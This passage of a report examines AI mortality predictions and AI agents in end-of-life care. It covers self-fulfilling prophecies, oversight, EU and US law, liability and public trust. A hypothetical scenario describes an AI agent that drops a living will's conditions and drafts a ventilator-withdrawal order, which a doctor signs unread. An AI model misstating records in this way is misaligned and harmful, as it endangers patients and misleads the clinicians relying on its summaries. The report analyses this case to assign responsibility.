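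Doctors' own predictions are also fallible. Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, asked doctors whether they would be surprised if an older emergency patient died within six months. Of the 3,479 patients, 13.3% died in that time. When the researchers set an AI model to catch the same share of deaths as the doctors (83.8%), it correctly identified 61.5% of the survivors, compared with the doctors' 50.8%. Adding the doctor's answer to the model barely improved how well it ranked patients by risk but made its probabilities more accurate, so the doctors seem to have had information that the model lacked.

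At that setting, only about a quarter of the patients whom the AI flagged would have died within six months. That is accurate enough to prompt a conversation about a patient's wishes, which was the purpose of the screening, but far too inaccurate to justify withdrawing treatment. A tool developed for one purpose can also end up being used for another. UPMC, a hospital system in Pittsburgh, points out that researchers developed the IMPACT calculator, which estimates outcomes after severe brain injury, to help design clinical trials, not to guide the care of individual patients.

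### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A prediction of death can cause the death it predicts if doctors withdraw treatment because of it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they no longer receive ECMO and die. When developers retrain the model on these deaths, its prediction for such patients falls to 0%. Because the hospital no longer gives them ECMO, it will not find out if the treatment has improved enough to save some of them.

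A model can look more accurate when doctors withdraw treatment from patients it predicts will die. Suppose doctors treat 200 patients, and 60 of the 100 with good prospects survive, along with nine of the 100 with poor prospects. A model that distinguishes only between these two groups would score 0.78 for ranking survivors above patients who die. If doctors instead stop treating the second group and those nine patients also die, the score rises to 0.86.

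van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this can happen under fairly ordinary conditions. In their example, a hospital reserves radiotherapy for cancer patients with a longer predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours shorten survival but also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. They die sooner, and the model still ranks patients well.

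A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding treatment. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start using it cannot have changed anyone's outcome. A helpful model, by contrast, may appear to become less accurate. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a warning of dangerously low blood pressure that prompts doctors to give fluids in time to prevent it, so the warning looks like a false alarm. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore keep a harmful tool and abandon a useful one.

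Doctors were making self-fulfilling predictions long before AI. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked 38 experts to review 1,431 patients in Pittsburgh who had died after their hearts were restarted, mostly because doctors withdrew life support. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert thought the patient would have had a 1% or better chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. That figure is high partly because each case had several reviewers and only one had to see that chance. All the reviewers saw at least a 1% chance in 15.9% of cases, and at least a 10% chance in only 18 cases. Nobody can know how many of these patients would have recovered, and training a model on their records would mean treating every death as inevitable.

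Comparing hospitals with different practices provides better evidence. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched cardiac arrest patients whose life support was withdrawn with similar patients from Korean and Italian groups in which doctors rarely or never withdrew it. No patient with at least two of the signs of severe brain damage in European guidelines made a good recovery in either setting. For these patients, the prediction of a poor outcome was not what prevented a good recovery.

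Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that up to 18% of patients with fewer signs might have recovered well if doctors had not withdrawn treatment. The comparison may be imperfect, because the patients came from separate studies and may have differed in ways that matching could not remove. But when treatment continued in matched patients with at least two signs, 15% of the Koreans and 25% of the Italians survived, all with severe disability.

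Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the problem in AI models. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate what would happen under a particular treatment, though these need very good data. They also propose randomly assigning some hospitals or units to use a model and others to work without it. Such a trial measures whether patients do better, which accuracy alone cannot establish, but it is slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the end.

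### What oversight consists of

Oversight starts before any doctor sees the tool's advice. A hospital can run a mortality model for some months without showing staff its predictions, then compare them with what happens to patients. Hiding the predictions keeps them from influencing treatment, though the doctors' own pessimism will still affect who dies. The Amsterdam model can't be tested this way because there is no outcome to compare its output with, so a hospital adopting it would have to repeat the experiment with its own doctors, and preferably with former patients and families as well.

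One unit may have too few patients to test an AI's predictions convincingly. Suppose the AI predicts a 95% risk of death for 40 of the unit's patients each year. Two should survive if the prediction is right, and four or five if the true risk is 89%. But even if the prediction is right, four or more would survive in about one year in seven. Hospitals would need to pool results or wait several years before relying on such extreme predictions.

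The team should tell the family that it used an AI tool and explain what the tool's number means. An example screen in the paper by Thoral and colleagues shows that only 9% of intensivists would continue treatment. A frightened relative could easily mistake this for a 9% chance of survival. If the tool predicts mortality, the doctor should explain how uncertain the estimate is. *The PALLI-AI Framework* (Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz, 2026), a checklist for AI in end-of-life care, favors a range, or a description of the best, worst and most likely outcomes, over a single figure.

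The doctor should also record why they followed or overruled the tool. If hospitals ask for reasons only when a doctor disagrees, as many probably would, agreeing becomes the easier choice, which encourages automation bias. A useful reason cites something specific about the patient, such as a scan the model did not include or a conversation with the surrogate. The record also helps the hospital monitor the tool, because the hospital cannot tell whether a prediction was wrong or helped prevent a death unless it knows how staff responded.

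A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of both the AI and the decision to withdraw treatment. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a cardiac arrest trial, offers a useful model. Before doctors may withdraw treatment because they expect a poor outcome, an experienced outside physician must formally assess the patient, at least 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. The physician does not know which treatment the patient received and makes no recommendation about withdrawal. When AI is used, this physician should give a prognosis before seeing the AI's. If the two prognoses disagree, the team has a reason to wait, repeat tests or offer a time-limited trial of treatment.

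Auditing outcomes is the hardest part of oversight, because a death after withdrawal appears to confirm the prediction. The most informative patients are those whose treatment continued despite a very poor prediction. The hospital should follow them for months or longer, because an audit that stops at discharge would miss later recoveries. In a University of Pittsburgh study of severe brain injury, described by UPMC, more than a third of patients who were fully dependent on care at three months could spend at least eight hours a day on their own by two years.

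A hospital could use Elmer and colleagues' method of having outside experts judge whether patients who died after withdrawal could have recovered. Their review took the experts 1,032 hours, or roughly 70 hours for every 100 deaths. A large hospital could manage that, but the experts often disagreed with each other, and they knew that the patients had died.

Finally, someone must have the power to switch the tool off. Mora-Delgado and colleagues want each tool to have a named owner who monitors changes in its performance and any sign that it is hastening deaths. They also want a clinician to authorise any step that starts or withdraws end-of-life care. They cite as a warning the Liverpool Care Pathway, a British protocol for dying patients that began with good intentions. Staff came to apply it as a mandatory routine, and it contributed to harm. An independent review recommended replacing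 it with individual care plans. An AI tool that staff consult for every patient could become a routine in the same way.

A hospital should decide in advance what would lead it to turn the AI tool off, such as poor calibration in one group of patients, an untested software update, or a run of cases in which outside experts think withdrawal was premature. The clinician in charge should not need the supplier's agreement to turn it off. Doctors also have to keep making their own prognoses while the tool is on, so that they can easily do without it.

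There is little evidence on whether hospitals do any of this well. Mora-Delgado and colleagues tried their checklist on four published studies of AI in end-of-life care. Where the items applied, no study adequately reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling predictions, or who was answerable for the tool and how they monitored it. Hospitals may have such arrangements without publishing them, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

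### Whether more consistent decisions would be better

The best argument for these tools is that a patient's survival should not depend on which doctor is on duty. In the study by Elmer and colleagues, one expert was more pessimistic than the group's middle estimate in nine of 12 cases, while another was more optimistic in 20 of 26. Both met the researchers' definition of an expert and saw the same information as the other reviewers. A family could hear a very different prognosis depending on which of the two they met.

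Some of the variation in these decisions is also linked to patients' social background. *Predictors and outcomes of withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a study of intensive care units in Singapore, found that patients in lower paying classes, whose bills the government subsidises more heavily, were more likely to have treatment withdrawn, even after the researchers accounted for age and severity of illness. Race and religion predicted whether treatment was withheld. Some of this may reflect what patients and families wanted, but a doctor who saw that most colleagues would continue treatment might at least ask why this patient was different.

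Prince and colleagues argue that doctors' judgements of futility are already subjective and opaque, so AI should be compared with current practice rather than with a perfect decision. This argument is persuasive for prognosis. A tested model could correct a doctor who is unusually pessimistic, or give a family evidence against a claim that recovery is impossible.

But consistency is only an improvement if the shared standard is a good one. In the Amsterdam model, age has the largest effect. If the 70-year-old in the worked example were 40 and all else were the same, the model predicts that 90% of doctors would continue treatment, compared with 28% if the patient were 85. The form already records frailty, life expectancy before the illness and expected disability separately, so the effect of age may reflect medical risks that the form leaves out, or a belief that older people have had their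 share of life. If the model makes that belief look like a professional norm, it could spread a bias that a single doctor would otherwise have applied to only a few patients.

Mora-Delgado and colleagues warn that a hospital's habits, more than a patient's condition, can determine when its doctors withdraw treatment. A model trained on past withdrawals would learn those habits as if they were facts about the illness.

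Disagreement between doctors also helps expose wrong predictions. Doctors discover that a pessimistic prediction was wrong when someone continues treatment anyway and the patient recovers. If every hospital followed the same model, fewer patients would be treated despite its pessimistic predictions, so its mistakes would be harder to find.

Pressure to act on a prediction may come from good motives. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, staff caring for people with advanced cancer expected a mortality model to prompt earlier conversations and referrals to palliative care. A social worker described patients who died in hospital after treatment that their families had believed would work. She thought such deaths would be more peaceful if there were a way to know that the patients would not recover. She may be right about those patients, but it is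 dangerous to treat a probability as knowledge that a patient will not recover, especially when the model has never been tested in the hospital using it.

A hospital could use the tool to make decisions somewhat more consistent, without treating it as the standard, by reviewing cases where a doctor's proposal differs greatly from the tool's prediction. If a doctor proposed withdrawal and the tool predicted that only 9% of colleagues would agree, a second intensivist would look at the case and check the fields on the form. If the tool predicted that 90% would agree, the doctor would still need all the usual evidence about the prognosis and the patient's wishes. A prediction could therefore delay a withdrawal, but it could not be used as a reason for one. This would not help a patient whose unusually optimistic doctor continued unwanted treatment, so the family should be able to ask for the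 same review.

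## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

No law requires hospitals to adopt all the oversight described above. Most AI laws apply to software makers or insurers, and few of them require a doctor to examine an AI system's output before approving it. A doctor who withdraws life support must still follow older laws on consent, surrogates and negligence, regardless of the tools used to prepare the order.

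### Consent and living wills

Pham (2025), in *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI*, points out that many existing laws cover AI in healthcare because they do not depend on the technology used. This is true of the laws on withdrawing life support. An AI system is neither the patient nor an authorised surrogate, so it cannot give consent. A living will can authorise withdrawal, but only once someone has established that the patient meets its conditions.

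Who must establish that a living will applies depends on the jurisdiction. In Pennsylvania, a living will takes effect when the attending doctor determines that the patient lacks capacity and is either permanently unconscious or in the final stage of an illness. Florida requires two doctors to examine the patient separately and sign their findings before anyone withdraws treatment. They must also determine whether the patient has any medical condition named in the living will. In Germany, the patient's representative checks whether the directive fits the present situation and discusses the treatment with the doctor. If the two disagree about what the patient wants, a court must approve the withdrawal.

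A doctor who signed an order without these steps would break the rules even if no AI were involved. Florida's law, which long predates AI in hospitals, comes closer to requiring an independent double check than any of the AI laws below.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, they must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice malfunctions. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, stop it safely, and remain aware of automation bias.

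Hospitals have duties too. *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that Article 26 requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gave doctors ten seconds to approve each order would probably not meet this requirement.

But Article 14 is about what the overseer is able to do. It does not require a doctor to examine every output, so a developer could comply fully while a doctor signed orders without reading them. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Except in some policing and border control uses, nobody may act on a match from these systems until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The AI Act has no such rule for an order to withdraw life support.

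Article 14 also does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For uses the AI Act lists individually, such as emergency triage, it moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Developers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, unless they significantly change its design. A medical device first sold in July 2028 could remain in use for years without complying with Article 14.

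Medical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess it before sale. According to the MDCG (2025), a group through which EU governments coordinate their rules on medical devices, devices in the middle and upper risk classes (IIa, IIb and III) qualify, while most in the lowest class do not. Software that informs treatment decisions normally belongs in class III if a wrong decision could cause death, so a mortality model sold for decisions about withdrawal should be covered. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not high-risk by this route, so Article 14 might not apply to a hospital that built its own version of the Amsterdam model.

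An AI agent that reads living wills is harder to classify. A medical device must have a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, but a developer could describe the agent as office software that finds a document and fills in a form. If regulators accepted that description, and the agent had no other high-risk use, Article 14 would not apply to it.

The developer's marketing could undermine this argument. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends on its sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documents. The draft also treats a component as safety-related if its failure could endanger someone, even if it is only meant to automate a task. Legislators have since narrowed the definition of a safety component, but an agent that could turn off a ventilator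 would presumably still meet it.

Adding a doctor's approval does not take a system out of the high-risk category either. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) makes this point about the individually listed uses, which require human oversight because they are high-risk. The draft guidelines also cover software that ranks emergency patients without assessing them clinically, so a European hospital could not avoid the rules by having a doctor confirm each ranking.

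These rules may change again. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with six abstentions, to remove overlapping requirements in the AI Act and the law on medical devices. The Commission would write separate rules for devices that use AI, and health institutions would still have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating with national governments. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members have a commercial interest in testing, but the warning deserves attention where an error could be fatal.

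### When an approval is too weak to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as withdrawing life support plainly does. For decisions that use health data, the exceptions to this right require either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. Otherwise the hospital must make sure that a person decides.

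Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human decision-maker must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a token human step. If doctors routinely signed whatever an AI agent drafted, these authorities would consider the hospital to be making automated decisions, despite the signatures. It is less clear how they would treat a single order signed unread by a doctor who normally checks.

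A 2023 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice may extend the rule. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding whether to lend. The court held that producing a score could itself be an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. A family could similarly argue that an agent's draft was the real decision and that the doctor's signature was a formality. It is unclear whether the court's reasoning applies to medical orders.

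Article 22 might also be of limited use after a patient dies. The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so relatives might struggle to bring a claim, even though the patient was alive when the hospital made the decision. A data protection authority could still investigate and fine the hospital.

### The FDA's test for decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software but not doctors' decisions. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, and its recommendations must be for health professionals. These professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

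The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions is still harder to exempt, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A preference predictor that gave its prediction directly to a patient's daughter would not qualify, because she is not a health professional.

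Software's exemption from FDA clearance depends on whether a clinician could review the basis for its recommendation. The software stays exempt even if a doctor approves the recommendation without reading it. This is a weakness, because the possibility of review justifies letting hospitals use the software without clearance, yet the FDA does not check whether the review happens.

An agent that drafts withdrawal orders does not clearly fit the exemption. The argument for exempting it would be stronger if it showed the doctor the exact passage of the living will and the conditions attached to it. If it showed only "patient refuses ventilation", the doctor could not assess the basis for the order without searching the record. The FDA might also consider an order ready for signature to be more than a recommendation.

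### State laws on medical necessity

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires much more of the person approving a decision. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The AI may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, or base its assessment solely on data about groups of patients. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make the decision, and must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

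Approving an AI system's output without reading it would clearly violate this rule. Spending 1.2 seconds on each claim, as ProPublica reported that Cigna did, would almost certainly violate it too.

Other states have passed similar laws, though their wording differs in ways that matter:

- In Arizona, since July 2026, an insurer's medical director must personally review a denial based on medical necessity, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.
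- Texas prohibits firms that review claims from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.
- Nebraska says only that AI may not be the sole basis for a denial, which leaves more room to argue that a quick human approval is enough.

These laws would apply if an insurer refused to pay for another week of intensive care, but they do not cover a hospital doctor who decides to withdraw a ventilator. A separate Texas law, SB 1188, does apply to doctors. Since September 2025, it has allowed health practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record, but they must tell patients that they use it and review every record created with AI to the standards of the state medical board. An order drafted with AI probably counts as such a record. If so, a Texas doctor who signed one without reading it would break this law.

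### Guidance from the WHO and the AMA

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot enforce its guidance on AI. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) recommends that governments, developers and health services keep humans in control of medical decisions and make someone answerable for harm. It also recommends that patients and clinicians help evaluate AI systems during development and use. A doctor who approved an order without looking at it would control the decision in name only, which is hard to reconcile with the guidance.

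The AMA's principles on AI, updated in 2024, are more specific about timing. They require defined points at which a human intervenes, and the greater the potential harm, the earlier a doctor should apply clinical judgement. A doctor should therefore be involved in a decision to withdraw life support well before a finished order appears on the screen.

The AMA also thinks liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and reduce it. If a hospital forces doctors to use an AI system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA would make the hospital liable. The principle is reasonable, though it would benefit the AMA's own members. Neither document is law, but a court could use either as evidence of what a careful doctor or hospital should have done.

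### Who would be liable for a misread living will

Suppose a 62-year-old man is on a ventilator with severe pneumonia. He is sedated, and his doctors expect him to recover. In his living will, he refused a ventilator only if he was terminally ill or permanently unconscious. An AI agent omits these conditions, writes "patient refuses ventilation" and drafts a withdrawal order. At the end of a long shift, a doctor signs it without opening the living will or calling the man's wife, whom he appointed to decide for him. A nurse removes the breathing tube, and the man dies.

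The doctor is the easiest person to hold liable. The agent's draft had no effect until the doctor signed it, and a competent doctor would have read the living will and spoken to the patient's wife. The patient's family would have to prove that the doctor's failure to do so caused his death, which should not be difficult because the patient was likely to survive. If he had been dying anyway, they might recover much less in damages. The medical board could also discipline the doctor, and in an extreme case the doctor could face a criminal investigation.

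Many US states protect clinicians who follow a living will in good faith. California's law, for example, lets them assume that the document was valid when the patient made it and has not been revoked. They must also follow accepted medical standards. The law protects a doctor who followed a document that later proved to be forged, but it would probably not protect one who never read the document.

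Blaming the agent would be a weak defence, because the living will was in the record and the doctor could have found the mistake by reading one page. The experiment on cancer treatment suggested that mock jurors may judge a doctor more favourably for following AI advice, but that case depended on a difficult medical judgement. The defence would be much stronger if the doctor had opened the document and the agent had displayed an altered version.

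The hospital could be liable in two ways. An employer is generally responsible for its employees' negligence, although many US hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the hospital could contest this. The family could also claim that the hospital itself was negligent, for example because it never tested the agent on living wills with conditions, or because its approval screen hid the source. In the EU, the duties in Article 26 would eventually give the family another argument if the agent counted as high-risk.

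The developer's liability is the least certain. A new EU directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the family would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. A court could presume the defect or the causal link if the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the developer owed the family, though the developer might recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital. Older law applies to software already on the market, and lawyers dispute whether that law treats software as a product.

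The directive does not cover negligence by doctors or hospitals, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed EU rules to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

US courts also disagree about when software is a product. The developer would probably argue that it owed its warnings to the doctor, that its contract required a clinician to check every order, and that the doctor's signature broke the causal link between its error and the death. The family could reply that it was foreseeable that a doctor would sign without reading the order, given the amount of published research on automation bias. Full FDA premarket approval can block many state-law claims, but a developer that kept its agent exempt from device regulation would not have that protection.

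Pham describes the division of responsibility among clinicians, developers and hospitals as legally complex, and no court is known to have decided a case like this one. Contracts could complicate it further, because a hospital may have agreed to cover the developer's legal costs. The family would probably sue all three and leave them to argue over how to divide the liability.

The case would be harder if the doctor had read the living will and made the same mistake as the agent. The doctor would then have examined the evidence, as SB 1120 requires of insurers' doctors and the GDPR guidelines require of human decision-makers, but the patient would still have died. A defence lawyer could cite the TRIAD surveys, in which most doctors misread living wills, to argue that a competent doctor might have made the same mistake. However, courts can find even a common practice unreasonable.

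## Whether safeguards change what the public thinks

Safeguards can make people more willing to accept medical AI, at least for ordinary diagnoses. In recent experiments, acceptance rose most when the AI was accurate and when a doctor was clearly in charge. But some safeguards reassure people while doing little to prevent errors, and people don't notice some of the effective ones. The experiments covered rashes, eye disease and hospital care in general, so their results may not apply to decisions to withdraw life support.

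### Trading one safeguard against another

If a survey lists safeguards one at a time, people can say they want all of them. A choice experiment shows which ones they would give up, because each option has some safeguards and lacks others. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) gave 3,000 US adults six pairs of imaginary clinic visits in which an AI system made an initial diagnosis of a rash from a photograph. The visits differed at random in the AI's accuracy, the data used to train it, who had approved it and whether a clinician was present.

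The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit, averaged over all the other features.

| Feature | Compared with | Rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner (GP) | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a GP | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a GP | Worse than a GP | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
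| Training data representative of the US population | No information | 11.9 |
| Approved by the FDA | Not approved | 11.1 |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | 11.1 |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy matters most depends on how accurate the AI is to begin with. Their highest figure for accuracy compares an AI that beats specialists with one that is worse than a GP, which few hospitals would knowingly use. If the AI is already as good as a GP, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present. For a tool that a hospital might buy, people may therefore care more about having a clinician present than about further gains in accuracy.

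Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, described an AI system in a German hospital to 3,030 people from a random sample of the population. For diagnosis, support was 0.41 points lower on a seven-point scale if the AI made decisions alone than if doctors made them with its help. An AI that was wrong as often as doctors got 0.78 points more support than one that was wrong more often, and 0.70 points less than one that was wrong less often.

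Support also fell by 0.86 points if doctors could not trace the AI's decisions and nobody monitored it. If doctors could partially trace them and someone occasionally monitored it, support fell by only 0.18 points. People seem to object much more to no checks than to imperfect ones. The experiment always changed traceability and monitoring together, so it is unclear which of them people cared about.

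*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 choice-experiment studies. How well the AI worked mattered most to people in 17 of 30 medical uses. But in Denmark and Singapore, people cared most about who was responsible for the decision. Explanations ranked first in a South African study but last among patients in a Chinese one. These rankings partly depend on which features the researchers included and how widely they varied them, as in the rash experiment.

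In one Australian study in the review, members of the public were willing to pay about US$79 for AI that assisted radiotherapy staff instead of acting autonomously, but only $2 to be asked for consent to the use of their data. All the choices in the review were hypothetical.

### What people mean by "the doctor makes the call"

For *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021), Richardson, Smith and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 US patients shortly before the pandemic. Participants wanted doctors to check the AI's recommendations, adapt them to the patient, have the final say and remain answerable for the result. "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool," one said. Some were happy for AI to tell a doctor what to do, as long as a person made sure it was working properly.

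These conversations took place before ChatGPT, but people still say much the same. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient councils at a US hospital network. The members expected a clinician to interpret the AI's output and make the final decision. In a survey before the interviews, they rated giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions only 1.38 out of 5 on average. Most were highly educated and nearly all were white, so other patients may have different expectations.

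Having a doctor make the decision is not always enough to make people comfortable with AI. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues asked 17 people to rate their comfort with five uses of AI. The participants gave 4.00 out of 5 to software that spotted a slipped disc a radiologist had missed, after which the radiologist confirmed it. They gave 1.68 to a virtual human that told a patient by video that they had diabetes, with no physician present, although a physician had already made the diagnosis. The group was tiny, but its ratings suggest that a family would want a doctor to be present as well as to sign the order to withdraw life support.

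People also care whether the doctor forms an opinion before or after AI does. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* surveyed 524 US adults about the diagnosis of a complex case. Most (62.8%) put the most trust in a physician who did not use AI, while 26.7% preferred a physician who made a diagnosis and then consulted AI. Only 7.8% preferred a physician who checked a diagnosis AI had already made.

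In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany, and then 570 in a second experiment, to imagine being patients at four eye appointments. In the first experiment, participants rated their trust in the doctor's decisions at 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 if the AI only highlighted features of the eye images, and 5.00 if it also suggested a diagnosis.

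In the second experiment, trust was 4.87 when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's suggested diagnosis together. It was 5.35 when the doctor assessed the images first, which was no lower than without AI (5.17). Several participants explained that a wrong suggestion could bias a doctor who had not assessed the images first. The participants were mostly women and averaged about 25 years old, so they are a poor match for the families of intensive care patients.

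This result may help explain why approval fell in the coma experiments even when a human made the final decision. The AI gave its recommendation first, so participants may have doubted that the doctor's judgement was independent. If so, approval might partly recover if the doctor reached a prognosis before seeing the AI's. An experiment could easily test this by reversing the order in the same story.

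### What happens when patients are told

Most Americans in Pew's survey wanted to know when a provider used AI, but knowing can make them trust the provider less. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) gave each of 1,762 US adults one of four descriptions of the same doctor. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's willingness to consult the doctor averaged 0.63 if the doctor never used AI and 0.50 if the description didn't mention AI. It fell to 0.34 if the doctor used AI moderately and 0.30 if extensively.

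That is a large drop, but participants were given ChatGPT as an example of the AI and weren't told how accurate it was or whether the doctor checked it. They may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a chatbot. In the second German experiment, people trusted the doctor's decisions more when AI highlighted features of the images than when the doctor used no AI. Patients' reactions therefore seem to depend heavily on what the AI does.

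Hospitals could avoid the drop by not disclosing their use of AI, but patients might find out later. Dina, Tent and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistance to Autonomy*, cite experiments in which patients reacted badly when doctors had not told them about using AI, and others in which acceptance rose when doctors endorsed the system and explained it. A doctor's explanation may raise acceptance partly because patients already trust the doctor, so it could be just as persuasive for a bad system.

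The people Stein and colleagues interviewed wanted to hear about AI well before a stressful or urgent moment, so a family meeting about withdrawal is a bad time to introduce it. A hospital could explain its tools when a patient is admitted, or a doctor could raise the subject when someone writes a living will. Stein and colleagues propose three levels of involvement (disclosure, assent and consent), depending on the risk and how much say the patient needs. AI advice on withdrawing life support would presumably belong at the highest level.

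Consent implies a right to refuse. Richardson's participants wanted that right, as well as the ability to correct the AI when it was wrong. Stein's participants were keen to be told about AI (4.48 out of 5) but fairly neutral about being able to opt out (3.33). The experiments above did not vary the right to refuse, so they cannot show how much it would reassure people. In intensive care, a surrogate would usually have to refuse on the patient's behalf.

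### Reactions to a specific cancer-detection tool

People may dislike the idea of medical AI more than they dislike a particular tool. In *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, Sobolev and Sleboda (2025) report that only 15.1% of 10,035 US adults surveyed in 2024 would trust AI at least as much as a human expert to diagnose a health problem. In another survey, 713 of these participants read about software that finds early signs of cervical cancer in images. They rated its potential at 3.71 out of 5, their excitement at 3.32, their trust at 3.18 and their fear at 2.54.

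Sobolev says in the Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025) that the gap between general views and reactions to a real example surprised the researchers. He thinks learning about such examples can help build trust. But the two surveys asked different questions. The first asked people to compare AI with an expert, and the researchers counted "not sure" as not trusting AI as much. The second told people that a tool was accurate and could revolutionise screening, then asked whether they trusted it, with no human alternative. Someone could prefer a doctor and mildly trust the software without contradiction.

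A specific description alone would probably not make AI acceptable for withdrawing life support. The coma experiments also described a specific case, and participants in one were told that the robot was highly competent, but objections remained. Cancer screening also offers an obvious benefit, since early detection could save a life. The closest equivalent for life support might be software that detects when a living will's conditions have not been met and stops a mistaken withdrawal. People might well welcome that, but their approval would not extend to software that recommended withdrawal.

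### Trust and trustworthiness

A safeguard can make people more willing to rely on a system without making the system more trustworthy, or the reverse. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* cites experimental evidence that people accept an algorithm's recommendations more readily when a human is involved, although the decisions do not necessarily become more accurate. A doctor who approves whatever the AI drafts could therefore reassure a family without protecting the patient.

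Training may have a similar effect. In the survey of 524 Americans, 93.9% said it was at least very important to their trust that doctors be trained in AI's limitations and errors. But in the Pakistani trial, ChatGPT's wrong advice misled doctors despite such training. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped.

Other safeguards prevent errors, usually without patients noticing. Making clinicians retype a patient's details, for example, prevents many wrong-patient orders. The public may similarly undervalue testing an AI system in the hospital that will use it. Bracic and colleagues argue that local checks can show whether a system works where patients will encounter it, yet local certification reassured people least. They did not measure whether local certification reduces errors, but there is good reason to think it could, because the mortality model's probabilities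 became less reliable in other hospitals.

People can also overlook a warning about bias. In the rash experiment, they were about as willing to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, male and wealthy patients as one whose training was not described. Perhaps they assumed the worst when they were told nothing.

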